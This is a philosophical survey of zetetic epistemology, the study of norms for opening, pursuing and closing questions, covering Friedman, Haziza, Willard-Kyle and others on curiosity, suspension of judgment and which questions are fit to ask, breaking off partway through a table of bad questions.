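# Zetetic rationality: when to open, pursue and close a question

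## Questions, inquiry and the norms that govern asking

Zetetic rationality is rationality in inquiry. Theories of it concern whether to take up a question, how to try to answer it, and when to let it go, whereas theories of rational belief concern which answers a person should accept given their evidence. Philosophers call norms of inquiry zetetic norms. Most of the literature on them is recent, though the topic is ancient.

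Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, introduces the subject with an example. Someone walking along a waterfront wonders why everyone calls their boat "S.S. something-or-other". The walker drops the question after a second because they are busy with the walk. A week later the walker wins a boat in a contest and has to name it. The question is now worth settling, so the walker searches online and learns that "S.S." stands for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Because the boat is a canoe, the walker leaves the prefix off.

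Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, can ask of this story whether the walker's evidence was good enough to justify the belief about steam screws, whether that belief amounted to knowledge, and whether it would have been all right, back on the waterfront, to guess the answer and believe it. Friedman complains that the field has mostly overlooked other questions, such as whether it was all right to wonder about boat names in the first place, whether the walker should have looked the answer up at once instead of strolling on, and what the best way to find out was and whether a worse one would have been acceptable.

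Some of this neglect was deliberate. *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* (Willard-Kyle 2023) quotes Richard Feldman, a defender of evidentialism (roughly, the view that one should believe what one's evidence supports). Feldman held that the choice of what to investigate depends on a person's interests and on what would make lives go better. He considered that a moral or practical matter and saw no reason for evidentialists to address it. Roderick Chisholm had earlier described a purely intellectual duty to try to accept each proposition one considers if and only if it is true. On his view, the duty applies once a person is considering a proposition, and there is no further intellectual assessment of whether it was worth considering. Willard-Kyle calls the resulting position the "no bad questions" view and concedes that few people have endorsed it outright.

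Older philosophers took more interest in inquiry. In *The Zetetic*, Falbo traces the subject back to Plato's *Meno*, with its puzzle about how anyone can look for what they do not know, and to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgment on everything and kept inquiring. Kant called such a sceptic "zeteticus", from a Greek adjective that means "disposed to inquire" and comes from a verb for seeking. Friedman, who adopted "zetetic" at the suggestion of the philosopher Harvey Lederman, uses it more loosely, for anything related to inquiry.

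Modern forerunners include Jaakko Hintikka, who built a logic of questions and answers, and Christopher Hookway, who argued in 2006 that epistemologists should study what makes someone good at inquiry. The current debate grew largely out of a series of papers by Friedman. Friedman (2013), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, argued that some states of mind have questions as their objects. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, tied inquiry to suspension of judgment, a neutral attitude that is more than a lack of belief, and held that one should not inquire into what one already knows. Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, extended the ban to what one already believes. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argued that norms of inquiry clash with familiar norms of belief, which led to a proposal to rebuild epistemology around inquiry. The debate continues, and Nygren (2026),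 writing in Swedish, recasts two of the proposed norms as principles connecting logic to thought and concludes that logic may constrain how people handle their questions as well as their beliefs.

### What a question is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, an interrogative sentence such as "Who wrote the *Meno*?" is notation for a question, which is something abstract, much as a declarative sentence is notation for a proposition. Unlike propositions, questions are not true or false, but they have answers, which are propositions.

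One influential theory, from the semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, treats a question as a way of dividing up the possibilities. Willard-Kyle's illustration is "Who among the Stooges was at the party?", where the Stooges are Moe, Larry and Curly. Each of the three either came or did not, which gives two times two times two, or eight, possibilities:

- none of them came;
- only Moe, only Larry, or only Curly came;
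- Moe and Larry, Moe and Curly, or Larry and Curly came without the third;
- all three came.

No two of these can both be true, and together they cover every case in which there was a party. Asking the question means asking which of the eight cells the actual world is in.

A complete answer rules out every cell but one. "Only Larry came" is a complete answer, and so is "None of them came". A complete answer can be false, as "Only Larry came" would be if Curly were the only guest. A partial answer rules out some cells but leaves more than one. "Moe came" rules out the four cells without Moe and leaves four, while "At least one of them came" rules out only one. The difference matters for norms of inquiry because someone who has learned only that Moe came still has more to find out.

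The reply "There was no party" fits in none of the eight cells. Anyone who gives it rejects the question by denying one of its presuppositions. By the standard definition, from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. "Who committed the murder?" presupposes that someone did. A question is sound if it has a true answer, so one false presupposition makes it unsound. Taken literally, the walker's first thought is unsound, since not everyone calls their boat "S.S." something. A week later the walker looked up what the letters stand for, a question that presupposes only that they stand for something.

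Dividing the possibilities into cells does not suit every question. For example, if someone asks "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", the reply "Ann isn't coming" disposes of the question without resolving it as the asker intended, and a simple partition cannot represent that difference. *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (Whitcomb and Millson 2024) uses a more flexible scheme, in which each question has a set of "direct answers", the propositions among which a person has to choose. "Who won the race: Smith or Jones?" has two. Direct answers may overlap, and they need not cover every possibility. When they do form a partition, they are the complete answers, so the choice of scheme makes little difference to most of the proposed norms.

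### From opening a question to settling it

Belief takes a proposition as its object (that it will rain), while wondering takes a question (whether it will rain). Friedman groups wondering with curiosity, contemplation and deliberation as interrogative attitudes, states of mind in which a person asks a question in thought. Philosophers disagree about what curiosity is, particularly whether it is a desire to know. Understanding a question is not an interrogative attitude, because one can understand "What kind of flower is that?" while already knowing the answer or not caring what it is.

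These attitudes separate inquirers from people who only perform the same actions. Friedman imagines an actor who prepares for a role by shadowing a detective, knocking on the same doors and making the same calls, but who does not care who robbed the bank. The actor is not inquiring into the robbery. Haziza, in *Norms of Inquiry*, adds that inquirers must also do something to find out the answer. Someone who is merely curious whether there is beer in the fridge is not inquiring until they check or ask somebody.

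Willard-Kyle uses the word less strictly and, for simplicity, treats "inquiring into" a question and "wondering about" it as synonyms. This is harmless as long as readers remember it, but a norm against wondering whether there is beer in the fridge is not automatically a norm against opening the fridge to check. "Active inquiry" is a safer term for doing something, in thought or in the world, to get an answer.

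Friedman also defines a person's research agenda as all the questions toward which they have an interrogative attitude at a given time. Friedman uses this to draw a timeline of a typical inquiry, with three points (A, B and C) and four intervals around them. The last column of the table below gives one thing a zetetic norm might settle at each stage.

| Part of the timeline | What happens | The walker | What a norm might settle |
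|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 1 | The question is not on the agenda | Has never thought about boat names | Whether the person should have thought of it sooner |
| Point A | The person opens the question | Wonders about "S.S." | Whether the question is fit to ask |
| Interval 2 | The question is open but idle | Lets a week go by | Whether it may wait |
| Point B | Active inquiry starts | Wins the boat, decides to find out | Whether this question deserves the effort |
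| Interval 3 | Active inquiry continues | Searches online | Which methods are good enough |
| Point C | The person settles the question | Reads "steam screw" and believes it | Whether the evidence supports the answer |
| Interval 4 | The question stays closed | Names the canoe | Whether to check again |

Many inquiries take a different course. Most questions never occur to a given person. Some inquiries end early because the inquirer gets bored, is interrupted or dies. Sometimes the answer turns up by accident before anyone has looked for it. An inquirer who comes to believe a false answer has still settled the question, and so has reached point C. Friedman leaves open whether the inquiry proper begins at A or at B.

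The familiar norms of epistemology apply mostly at the end of an inquiry, when a person's evidence either is or is not good enough for belief. Friedman grants that they also apply earlier, because people keep forming beliefs about other things while they inquire. Still, these norms leave much of the inquiry uncovered. At the start, a person's open questions should presumably fit with what they know and believe, and with each other. Friedman suggests that someone wondering whether Joe or Ali went to the party should also be wondering whether Joe went, or whether Ali did.

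Even faint curiosity puts a question on a person's agenda, so agendas hold many questions, from life's great mysteries to where a bill has gone. Friedman (2024), in *inquiry in epistemology*, describes an ordinary morning as a series of small inquiries: the time, the email, whether there is any tea left, whether there is time for a run. Nobody can work on every question at once. Which should go first depends on how much the person wants or needs the answer, what the answer is worth, how likely they are to get it and how hard the work would be. Friedman offers no formula for weighing these factors against one another.

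Once an inquiry has begun, the norms become strategic. Suppose someone in the living room wants to know whether the stove is off. They could walk to the kitchen, or they could drive to the office, ring a neighbour who has a key, and have the neighbour look at the stove and post the answer in a letter. Walking is clearly better, but both plans would produce a justified belief about the stove, so a theory that assesses only the quality of the final belief gives no reason to prefer walking.

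### What a norm of rationality forbids

The norms discussed here concern mistakes of reason, rather than social or moral mistakes such as asking a stranger an intrusive question, which may be rude or even wrong. The usual model for a mistake of reason is inconsistent belief. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not has made such a mistake, regardless of whether it is raining. Whitcomb and Millson suspect that faults in wondering are mostly structural in the same way, meaning that the person's mental states fail to fit together. They allow that these faults might instead resemble unjustified belief or the failure to take the means to one's ends, or might be peculiar to inquiry.

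If the fault lies in a combination, it matters how one words the norm. Consider a traveller who believes that the train leaves at seven and is nevertheless inquiring into when it leaves. Friedman's no-belief norm, which forbids inquiring into a question while believing a complete answer to it, has two possible readings:

- Wide scope: one ought not to be in both states at once, believing that the train leaves at seven and inquiring into when it leaves.
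- Narrow scope: if one believes that the train leaves at seven, one ought not to inquire into when it leaves.

On the narrow reading, a traveller who believes the answer is "seven" ought to stop asking. On the wide reading, the traveller can comply either by stopping asking or by giving up the belief. Suppose the traveller now notices that "seven" came from a timetable two years out of date. The sensible course is to give up the belief and look again. Both norms permit this once the belief is gone, but until then only the inquiry counts as a mistake under the narrow norm, although the problem plainly lies more with the belief. Friedman states the no-belief norm with wide scope, so a person may reopen any question, provided they first give up their belief about the answer. Other considerations, such as the age of the timetable, determine whether to give up the belief or the inquiry.

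Most, but not all, of the norms in this literature have wide scope. Haziza points out that Friedman first stated a narrow-scope version of the norm against inquiring into what one knows, but was willing to accept a wide-scope version. The narrow version is less problematic for this norm, since what a person knows is at least true.

Calling a combination of attitudes irrational does not mean blaming the person who has it. Whitcomb and Millson insist on this point, which they need because some of the norms they discuss are very demanding. In *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb defend a norm that makes it irrational to wonder about a question whose answer already follows from what one knows. Logical truths follow from everything, so a student violates this norm by wondering whether a long formula holds when it is a logical truth. Willard-Kyle and colleagues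 accept this result but reply that the student has a good excuse. They add that the irrationality belongs to the student's attitudes rather than to the student, just as a brave person can do one cowardly thing. They also compare their norm to the requirement that a person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, which many philosophers accept even though no human fully meets it.

The distinction is fair, but it lets a defender dismiss any counterexample. Whenever a critic describes a sensible person who breaks a norm, the defender can answer that the person has an excuse. That answer is convincing only if there is separate evidence that the attitudes clash. Friedman proposes a test that could provide this evidence: whether we can make sense of someone holding all the attitudes together while fully aware of them. We can easily imagine someone with contradictory beliefs they have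 never compared, but it is much harder to imagine someone keeping both beliefs while clearly aware of both.

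## What it is to have a question open in one's mind

Whether two attitudes conflict depends on what they are. If curiosity is a kind of desire, it should be open to the same criticisms as other desires, but if it is a way of being undecided, it should conflict with having made up one's mind. Some philosophers doubt that curiosity is the right state of mind to study.

### A desire to know, or an attitude to a question

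On one long-standing analysis, curiosity is a desire to know. Just as someone who wants tea wants it to be true that they drink tea, someone curious about who won the match wants it to be true that they know who won. *Curious to Know* (Haziza 2022) defends this analysis against a rival it calls interrogativism. Interrogativists hold that curiosity is a basic attitude to a question, such as "Who won?", and need not include any thought about knowledge. Jane Friedman proposed this view in 2013 and Peter Carruthers developed it in 2018, both influenced by a 2010 paper by Dennis Whitcomb.

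Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, argues that an attitude to a question cannot be a bundle of attitudes to its possible answers. Take the question "What is the earth's core made of?" Its possible answers include nickel, sulphur and corduroy. Nobody could list them all, and someone who has never heard of sulphur cannot have any attitude to the proposition that the core consists of it. Yet that person can understand the question and be undecided about it. Friedman's main target is suspension of judgment, but much of the reasoning also applies to curiosity and wondering. The argument does not count against the desire-to-know view, because on that view the whole question is part of what is desired, as in wanting to know what the core is made of.

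The simplest form of the desire-to-know view has counterexamples. A person who has to refill a prescription wants to know whether the pharmacy is open, but need not be curious about it. People can also want to keep knowledge they already have, which isn't curiosity either. Friedman adds the case of a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. Someone could be very curious about what is in the box and still not want to know.

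Haziza responds by narrowing the kind of desire that counts as curiosity. It is an intrinsic desire, a desire for knowledge for its own sake, which excludes the pharmacy case. It is also a desire to *come* to know, to pass from ignorance to knowledge. Other desires can outweigh it, just as a wish to eat less may outweigh a wish for chocolate. The person facing the box wants to know what is inside, but they want to stay alive more.

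Part of Haziza's evidence is that curiosity behaves like a desire. It moves people to act, varies in strength, and can be frustrated or satisfied. Only knowledge seems to satisfy it. For example, someone who believes, because of the odds, that their lottery ticket lost can still be curious whether it did. The rest of the evidence is linguistic. "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know why" sounds like a contradiction. So does "Ann is curious to see the flat, but she has no desire to see it". Haziza points out that philosophers had ignored the phrase "curious to do something", and proposes that it means wanting to do the thing in order to know something. This would explain why "I'm curious to go to sleep" is puzzling until the speaker adds that sleep always brings them strange new experiences.

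Interrogativists can answer some of this. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman accepts that we can truly describe inquirers as wanting to know, but holds that this is true simply because they have the question on their agenda. They don't need a further desire about knowledge. An interrogativist could also say that "curious to see the flat" reports a desire that curiosity has produced, so the phrase doesn't show that curiosity is itself a desire.

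Whitcomb combines the two views, holding that curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies but that its content is just the question. Haziza objects that Ann may want to know what Bob is doing and may also want to see what he is doing. These are different desires, because a phone call could satisfy the first but not the second. If the content of both were just "What is Bob doing?", it could not explain how they differ.

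### A creature without the concept of knowledge

The main argument for interrogativism concerns animals and young infants. Suppose a cat hears scratching behind a cupboard, sniffs at the gap and walks round to look from the other side. We would call a human who did this curious, so Carruthers (2018) thinks we should call many animals curious too. But cats and young infants presumably have no concept of knowledge. If curiosity were a desire to know, they would apparently need a desire about their own knowledge. Carruthers therefore explains curiosity as a basic attitude of questioning that does not depend on language. On this view, the cat has a question about what is scratching, and its curiosity ends when it comes to believe an answer.

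Haziza replies, first, that people also say that a cat wants to look out of the window and that an infant wants to see what is under the bed, and looking and seeing are states of the creature's own mind too. Second, if everyday descriptions or similarities in behaviour are enough to show that animals are curious, they are enough to show that animals want to know. Interrogativists may answer that wanting to know takes more concepts than being curious does, but they would then be assuming the point in dispute.

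Haziza's other reply is that a desire to know does not require the concept of knowledge. Carruthers agrees that curious animals can detect their own ignorance and respond to it. According to Haziza, if an agent can tell whether a condition holds, and reliably brings it about when it does not, then that condition can be the content of the agent's mental states, whatever concepts the agent has. The cat can therefore want to know what is behind the cupboard. This principle needs some restriction, since a thermostat also detects that a room is cold and reliably warms it. Haziza applies it only to agents, so the reply depends on what makes the cat an agent. But interrogativists have a similar problem, because they have to explain how a cat without language can represent a question.

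Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, doubts the assumption that simple creatures cannot represent mental states. Psychologists long believed that children could not represent beliefs until about age four and a half. In a 2005 experiment, however, 15-month-olds looked longer, apparently surprised, when a person who should have had a false belief about an object's location searched where it really was. Researchers have reported similar results for 7-month-olds, crows and chimpanzees. These experiments weaken the argument from simple minds but do not refute it, because they test whether a creature keeps track of what others believe, whereas a desire to know concerns the creature's own knowledge.

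On both accounts, the cat is in a state that begins in ignorance and normally ends when it finds out the answer. The accounts differ on whether that state is a desire about the cat's own knowledge, and the cat's behaviour alone does not settle this.

### Intending to find out

Curiosity may not be what makes someone an inquirer. In *What is it to have an inquisitive attitude?*, Gaultier (2024) assumes that everyone who inquires into a question shares some attitude towards it, and examines four candidates: doubt, curiosity, epistemic desire and wondering. An epistemic desire is a desire to improve one's epistemic position on a question, for instance by coming to know the answer.

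None of the four fits every case easily. Masny describes a mildly depressed detective with thirty years' service who takes on yet another bicycle theft. The detective interviews witnesses and wants to do the job properly, but is not at all curious about who took the bicycle. So a person can apparently inquire without curiosity. Drucker, in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, treats wondering as an activity, that of considering possible answers in order to reach a better view of them, but people do not stop being inquirers every time they turn to something else. Epistemic desire is broader than wondering. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* argues that nobody can wonder about a question without some such desire, although one can have the desire without wondering. But many people want to know things that they never try to find out. The philosopher Charles Peirce described doubt in 1877 as a state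 that drives people to inquire until it is gone. That suits someone whose opinion has been shaken better than it suits the walker on the waterfront, who had no opinion about "S.S." to doubt.

Daniel Friedman, in *Intentions and Inquiry*, proposes intention instead. ("Friedman" alone still refers to Jane Friedman, a different philosopher.) On this account, an inquirer intends to answer a question by forming a settled attitude to a complete answer. A settled attitude commits a person to the truth of the answer, so they rely on it in thought and action. Belief, knowledge, understanding and certainty all qualify, but a hunch does not. The intention also specifies which of these attitudes the inquirer seeks, so one person may intend to form a belief about whether the stove is off and another to become certain of it. Inquiry starts when someone acts on such an intention, and it continues for as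 long as they keep the intention and it guides them.

Two examples support the account. A disenchanted scientist runs experiments on an assigned problem without curiosity or wonder. The scientist is plainly inquiring, and the intention to solve the problem explains why. A day-dreamer wonders about the charges of subatomic particles but does not plan to learn anything about them. Daniel Friedman argues that communities need to distinguish this person from a physicist who works on the subject, because they must decide whom to support and consult. The physicist remains an inquirer even over lunch, because the intention to learn about the subject persists.

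The account can also handle people who only pretend to inquire. Jane Friedman imagined a detective, Morse, who investigates a murder he knows he committed. Daniel Friedman suggests asking what Morse would do if he came close to decisive evidence. A real inquirer would collect it, but Morse would hide it because he only intends to look like an inquirer.

This account places the start of an inquiry at point B, when active inquiry begins, rather than point A, when the person opens the question. Daniel Friedman allows that others may use "inquiry" more broadly, but insists that the intention distinguishes serious inquirers. That seems right, but the day-dreamer does have a question open in mind, and an account of intention does not explain that state. The account needs to add another state, such as curiosity or a questioning attitude, to cover the time when a question is open but the person isn't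 pursuing it.

### Inquiry and suspension of judgment

Jane Friedman proposes that one state, suspension of judgment, is present whenever a question is open. *Why Suspend Judging?* argues that a person inquires into a question if and only if they suspend judgment about it. Friedman uses "inquiring" here to mean only having the question on one's research agenda.

The thesis requires that suspending judgment be more than believing no answer. Rocks believe no answers, and people have no beliefs about matters they have never considered, but neither is suspending judgment. Requiring that the person has considered the matter is not enough, since they might have considered it only briefly and lack a belief for some unrelated reason. Adding a mental act does not help either, because suspension is a state that lasts. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman had already tried adding conditions to non-belief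 and concluded that the missing ingredient is an attitude of neutrality about the matter.

Grammar suggests that suspending judgment also has a question as its object. "Alice is suspending judgment about whether it will rain" is good English, while "Alice is suspending judgment that it will rain" is not. Friedman does not regard the grammar as decisive, and Masny thinks it cannot by itself show what the attitude is about.

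If suspension is an attitude, we need to explain why anyone would adopt it. Poor evidence is a reason not to believe, but a person can comply with that reason by having no attitude at all. Friedman's answer is that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. This idea has old precedents. Descartes began the inquiry of the *Meditations* by suspending judgment on whatever he meant to investigate. Sextus Empiricus, the main source for Pyrrhonian scepticism, wrote that dogmatists think they have discovered the truth and certain members of Plato's Academy assert that nobody can grasp it, but "the Sceptics are still investigating". The word "sceptic" originally meant an inquirer. Sextus adds that people can consistently go on investigating how things are if they admit that they do not know, but not if they think they already know. Friedman concludes from these passages that suspenders, and only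 suspenders, are inquirers, though she acknowledges that other passages in Sextus complicate the picture.

Friedman starts with the sentence "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won", which sounds terrible. People can nevertheless be in both states at once. Someone who knows that their keys are in their tennis bag may forget this for twenty minutes and wonder where the keys are. Friedman concludes that the two states can coexist but ought not to, and calls this the ignorance norm. The states conflict because a curious person treats the question as open, while a person who knows the answer has closed it. According to Friedman, treating a question as open in this sense just is suspending judgment about it. Knowing involves believing, so the person with the keys both believes an answer and suspends judgment, which is a conflict much like having two contradictory beliefs.

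Masny finds gaps in this argument. Avery Archer has denied that wondering always conflicts with knowledge, since wondering where the keys are may be the only way to jog one's memory. Even when there is a conflict, it need not come from a further attitude. It is irrational to intend to run a marathon in under an hour while knowing that the record is about two hours, but nobody explains this by claiming that the intention involves suspension. Masny also questions why suspension should be the attitude that all the others share. Curiosity conflicts with knowledge too, so the same reasoning would imply that all inquirers are curious, but the apathetic detective inquires without curiosity.

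This last objection seems the most damaging, because it blocks Friedman's conclusion even if the conflict is real. Friedman has since described the interrogative attitudes as, in a way, modes of suspending judgment. That would give suspension a special place among them, but it is more a restatement of her view than an argument for it.

Matthew McGrath presses another objection, which goes back to Friedman's earlier work. Suppose someone starts to think about a question for the first time and immediately faints. They seem to have fainted before suspending judgment. Friedman now rejects this verdict. People usually do reflect before they suspend judgment, but on Friedman's view this reflection comes before inquiry begins. They first take in the question, search their memory for an answer and find none. They open the question only after that, and opening it involves suspending judgment.

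**From suspension to inquiry.** Friedman regards this direction as more speculative and offers several considerations for it, none meant to be decisive. One is that someone who knows Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari should neither wonder what colour his Ferrari was nor suspend judgment about it. If suspending judgment puts a question on one's agenda, that would explain why both are inappropriate. Friedman also appeals to the ordinary meaning of "suspend". Officials suspend a match for rain when they plan to resume it, and otherwise they cancel it. Suspending judgment likewise suggests that one still means to judge.

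But people often suspend judgment on questions that they have no hope of answering. Friedman replies that they can keep such questions open without working on them. Nobody can find out how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, but there is nothing wrong with being deeply curious about it. Masny objects that Friedman also links suspension to aiming to judge, and that it is usually inappropriate to aim at what one believes to be impossible, such as jumping across the English Channel.

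### The agnostic who has stopped asking

The hardest case for Friedman is a settled agnostic, such as someone who weighed the arguments about God years ago, concluded that nobody can answer the question, and stopped inquiring. In *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, Archer argues that agnostics need not be inquiring and that no norm links agnosticism to inquiry. For Archer, agnosticism is a rational response to evidence that one has considered competently and found too weak to establish either answer, and its purpose is not to serve inquiry.

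McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, accounts for such people by distinguishing three ways of being neutral:

| State | What it is | What can justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnosticism | Having middling confidence, too weak for belief or disbelief | How strong one's present evidence is | Someone with no interest in football whose evidence favours neither of two goalkeepers |
| Suspension | Putting off judgment until later, or until some condition holds | The prospect of better evidence or a clearer head | A patient waiting for a definitive test |
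| Inquiry | Aiming to find out the answer | The value of the answer and the chance of getting it | A baseball umpire trying to call a pitch |

A patient has suspicious spots on the skin. Similar spots were harmless before, so there is good reason to think these are too, but a conclusive result will arrive in a few days. That is a reason to wait before judging, but not to become less confident now. An umpire who is trying to reach a judgment at once is inquiring without putting judgment off. McGrath doubts that a Pyrrhonian would be in the umpire's position, since Pyrrhonians used their arguments to hold judgment back. Someone can also put off judgment without inquiring, by taking a hopeless question off their agenda while remaining ready to judge if evidence turns up.

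In their later exchange, McGrath describes a person who has to judge whether someone should lose their job. Better evidence will arrive next week, and the person fears jumping to a conclusion before then. McGrath thinks that if they could make themselves incurious until it came, they would still be suspending judgment. Friedman replies that the thesis requires only some interest in the answer, however faint, and not curiosity in addition to suspension. If a genie removed all interest, the person would return to what Friedman calls the null state, in which they believe no answer and have no attitude to the question. Keeping an attitude going takes effort, and Friedman sees no reason why anyone would do so for a question they do not care about.

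This reply works better for the person in McGrath's story than for the settled agnostic. It risks making it true by definition that anyone who lacks interest in a question is not suspending judgment on it. McGrath had also already described how an attitude without interest could affect what someone can rationally believe. Someone who is agnostic about supernatural beings, and who knows that God would be one, cannot rationally believe in God. Merely having no attitude to supernatural beings would not make that belief irrational. Friedman suggests that people can keep track of their ignorance through beliefs about what they do not know, and such beliefs might partly explain the irrationality. But it seems more natural to say that the settled agnostic has a neutral opinion than that they have none.

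Friedman's 2017 paper falls back on a narrower thesis if there are several kinds of suspension, restricting it to "active suspension", the kind that involves keeping a question open. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, also argues that there is more than one way of being neutral and that these ways relate differently to inquiry. The restricted thesis is plausible, but it no longer covers everyone epistemologists call agnostic.

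### When one is entitled to ask

These accounts set different conditions for being curious or wondering. On Haziza's account, curiosity makes sense for people who do not yet know the answer, and it need not outweigh their other desires, so someone can be entitled to be curious about the deadly box without being entitled to open it. Interrogativism identifies the object of curiosity but does not by itself set a standard for being curious. Friedman supplies one by comparing curiosity and wondering to asking somebody a question, which is normally strange if one already has the answer (helping a friend practise for a test is an exception).

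The intention account is stricter, because intentions are subject to the demands of planning. They should fit with one's other plans, and they should not aim at what one believes is already done. Daniel Friedman gives the example of a newly sworn-in president who intends to become president. Having an intention also puts one under some pressure to persist with it. Idle wondering is not subject to these demands, so someone who day-dreams about the charges of particles does nothing wrong by never looking them up.

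If suspending judgment goes with inquiring, as Friedman holds, a reason to inquire is typically a reason to suspend judgment. Friedman accepts that such reasons can be practical, so, surprisingly, a cash prize for discovering who designed a bridge could give someone a reason to suspend judgment about who did. McGrath wants to preserve the traditional view that only a person's present epistemic position can justify belief, disbelief or the neutral attitude that belongs with them. On McGrath's division, the prize could justify inquiring, and a payment for waiting could justify putting off judgment, but neither could justify being half-confident that a particular architect was responsible.

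Some questions cannot sensibly be held open on any of these accounts. Someone who knows that Jefferson had no Ferrari, for example, cannot sensibly hope to learn its colour, plan to settle on an answer, or stay undecided between red and black.

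## Which questions are fit to be asked

Plato's *Meno* contains a dilemma about inquiry. People cannot inquire into what they know, because they have no need to look, or into what they do not know, because they would not know what to look for. The first half suggests that an inquirer must lack the answer, and several philosophers now defend this as a norm. The second half suggests that an inquirer must already know something.

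Inquirers need some grasp of what they are looking for, but they cannot already have the answer, or nobody would ever learn anything by asking. Willard-Kyle contrasts demanding readings of Plato with a lighter one, on which inquirers need only a target, meaning that they can specify what they want to discover. Haziza adds that partial knowledge is enough to escape Meno's dilemma. Someone who has lost their keys does not know where they are, but knows what they look like and so will recognise them on finding them.

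### Knowing that there is an answer

Willard-Kyle proposes a knowledge norm for inquiry that falls between these two readings. Under this norm, one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. The answer must be complete and direct, so a reply that denies a presupposition, such as "There was no party", does not count. Combined with the norm against inquiring into what one knows, it requires inquirers to know that there is an answer without knowing what it is.

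Asking who committed a murder presupposes that somebody did, so a detective who cannot tell whether there has been a murder should not yet be wondering who committed it. But not every "who" question presupposes that there is somebody to name. "Nobody" is a perfectly good answer to "Who is coming with me?"

Willard-Kyle gives three arguments for the norm. One starts from questions that seem wrong to wonder about, such as "Why does the sun set in the east?" and "Why does 2 + 2 = 5?" Neither has a true answer, which suggests that nobody ought to inquire into a question without one. Friedman's more cautious explanation is that it is wrong to inquire into a question that one *knows* has no true answer. Willard-Kyle replies that if wondering about such questions were otherwise fine, it would be odd if merely learning that one was doing so made it wrong. This reply isn't conclusive, since it is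 reasonable to set off for a shop that has closed down until one learns that it has closed.

Another argument for the knowledge norm comes from what people can sensibly say. "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?" sounds terrible. So does asking Dan why he ate all the ice cream while admitting that you don't know whether he ate it. The norm explains both, if people who sincerely ask a question aloud are normally also wondering about it.

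The remaining argument is that people can show off by asking questions. For example, a history enthusiast might interrupt a tour guide who has mentioned Grover Cleveland's presidency and ask whether the guide means the first term or the second, non-consecutive one. By asking, the enthusiast shows that they know Cleveland served two separate terms. People couldn't show off their knowledge this way if asking required only ignorance.

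These last two arguments may be about presupposing rather than asking, since people can also show off with statements that take some obscure fact for granted. Willard-Kyle accepts that there may be a general norm against presupposing what one does not know, but notes that a norm for speech would not cover silent wondering. A more general norm might cover it, but we would still need to know what each question presupposes, which depends on what questions are.

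### "Is Earth or Mars the largest inner planet?"

Suppose someone has no idea how the four inner planets, Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, compare in size, and wonders, "Which is the largest inner planet, Earth or Mars?" The question allows only two complete answers, but the person has not ruled out Mercury or Venus. They should ask which of the four is the largest.

Earth is in fact the largest, so the question has a true answer. A norm that forbids only questions without true answers therefore does not forbid this one. Friedman's more cautious norm does not forbid it either, since the person does not know that the question lacks an answer.

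Requiring the person to believe that there is an answer does not help much. They could meet that requirement by deciding, for no reason, that the largest must be Earth or Mars. That belief would be true, so it would also satisfy a norm requiring true belief, but a lucky guess does not make the question any more sensible.

Knowing that the question has a true partial answer is not enough either. The person knows that Earth and Mars are not both the largest, so at least one of "It isn't Earth" and "It isn't Mars" must be true. Each is a partial answer because it would rule out one of the two options. But knowing that at least one of them is true doesn't rule out Venus.

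The knowledge norm identifies the fault, because the person does not know that either complete answer is true. But a norm requiring *justified* belief would identify it equally well, since the person has no justification for ignoring Venus. Willard-Kyle prefers the knowledge version but regards the justified-belief version as a friendly alternative. The difference matters when someone has good evidence for something false.

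### Evoked questions

Logicians had already worked out a similar idea. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers such as P. F. Strawson said that some questions "do not arise", for instance whether phlogiston is dangerous, since phlogiston does not exist. In the 1990s, the logician Andrzej Wiśniewski defined evocation, a precise notion meant to capture when a question arises. It belongs to inferential erotetic logic, which studies how questions follow from statements and from other questions.

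Take a question with direct answers A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, the propositions among which it asks a person to choose. A body of information evokes the question if and only if:

1. the information entails that at least one of A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is true;
2. the information does not entail any particular one of them.

For example, the information that either Moe or Larry spilled the juice evokes the question "Was it Moe or Larry?" The information that somebody spilled it does not evoke this question. Condition 1 fails because it might have been Curly. If we add to the original information that Moe was out of the room and could not have done it, the answer "Larry" follows and condition 2 fails.

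Willard-Kyle and colleagues turn this into a norm: it is rational to wonder about a question only if one's background information evokes it. They prefer to count what a person knows as their background information. On that reading, the norm yields two bans:

- **A ban on asking what one's knowledge answers.** Suppose a person knows a direct answer to a question. Every proposition entails itself, so their knowledge entails that answer. Condition 2 fails, and they ought not to wonder about the question.
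- **A ban on asking what one's knowledge does not show to be answerable.** Suppose a person's knowledge leaves open that none of the direct answers is true. Condition 1 fails, and again they ought not to wonder.

The first ban covers more than the usual norm against asking what one knows. Matt knows that there are only two places his wallet could be, his pocket and his nightstand. He also knows that his pocket is empty, but he has not put the two facts together and wonders where the wallet is. He does not know the answer, but his knowledge entails it. The second ban is slightly weaker than the knowledge norm, which requires a person to know that the question has an answer. Under the second ban, it is enough that this follows from what they know.

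Part of the case for the norm is that several fields arrived at it largely independently. One is inquisitive epistemic logic, which represents a person by the possible worlds their knowledge leaves open, together with the pieces of information that would settle all their questions. These pieces must jointly cover exactly the worlds left open. The person's questions therefore have true answers in every world they consider possible, which means they know their questions are answerable. The definition of wondering then excludes questions whose answers they know. The agreement between fields is striking, but a model in which people wonder only about answerable questions does not show that real people ought to do the same.

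The rest of the case comes from examples. Willard-Kyle and colleagues identify six kinds of bad question that the norm explains:

| Kind | Example | Why the asker's knowledge does not evoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | "How was the burger you ate? And why haven't you eaten anything?" | The presuppositions contradict each other, so nobody can know both |
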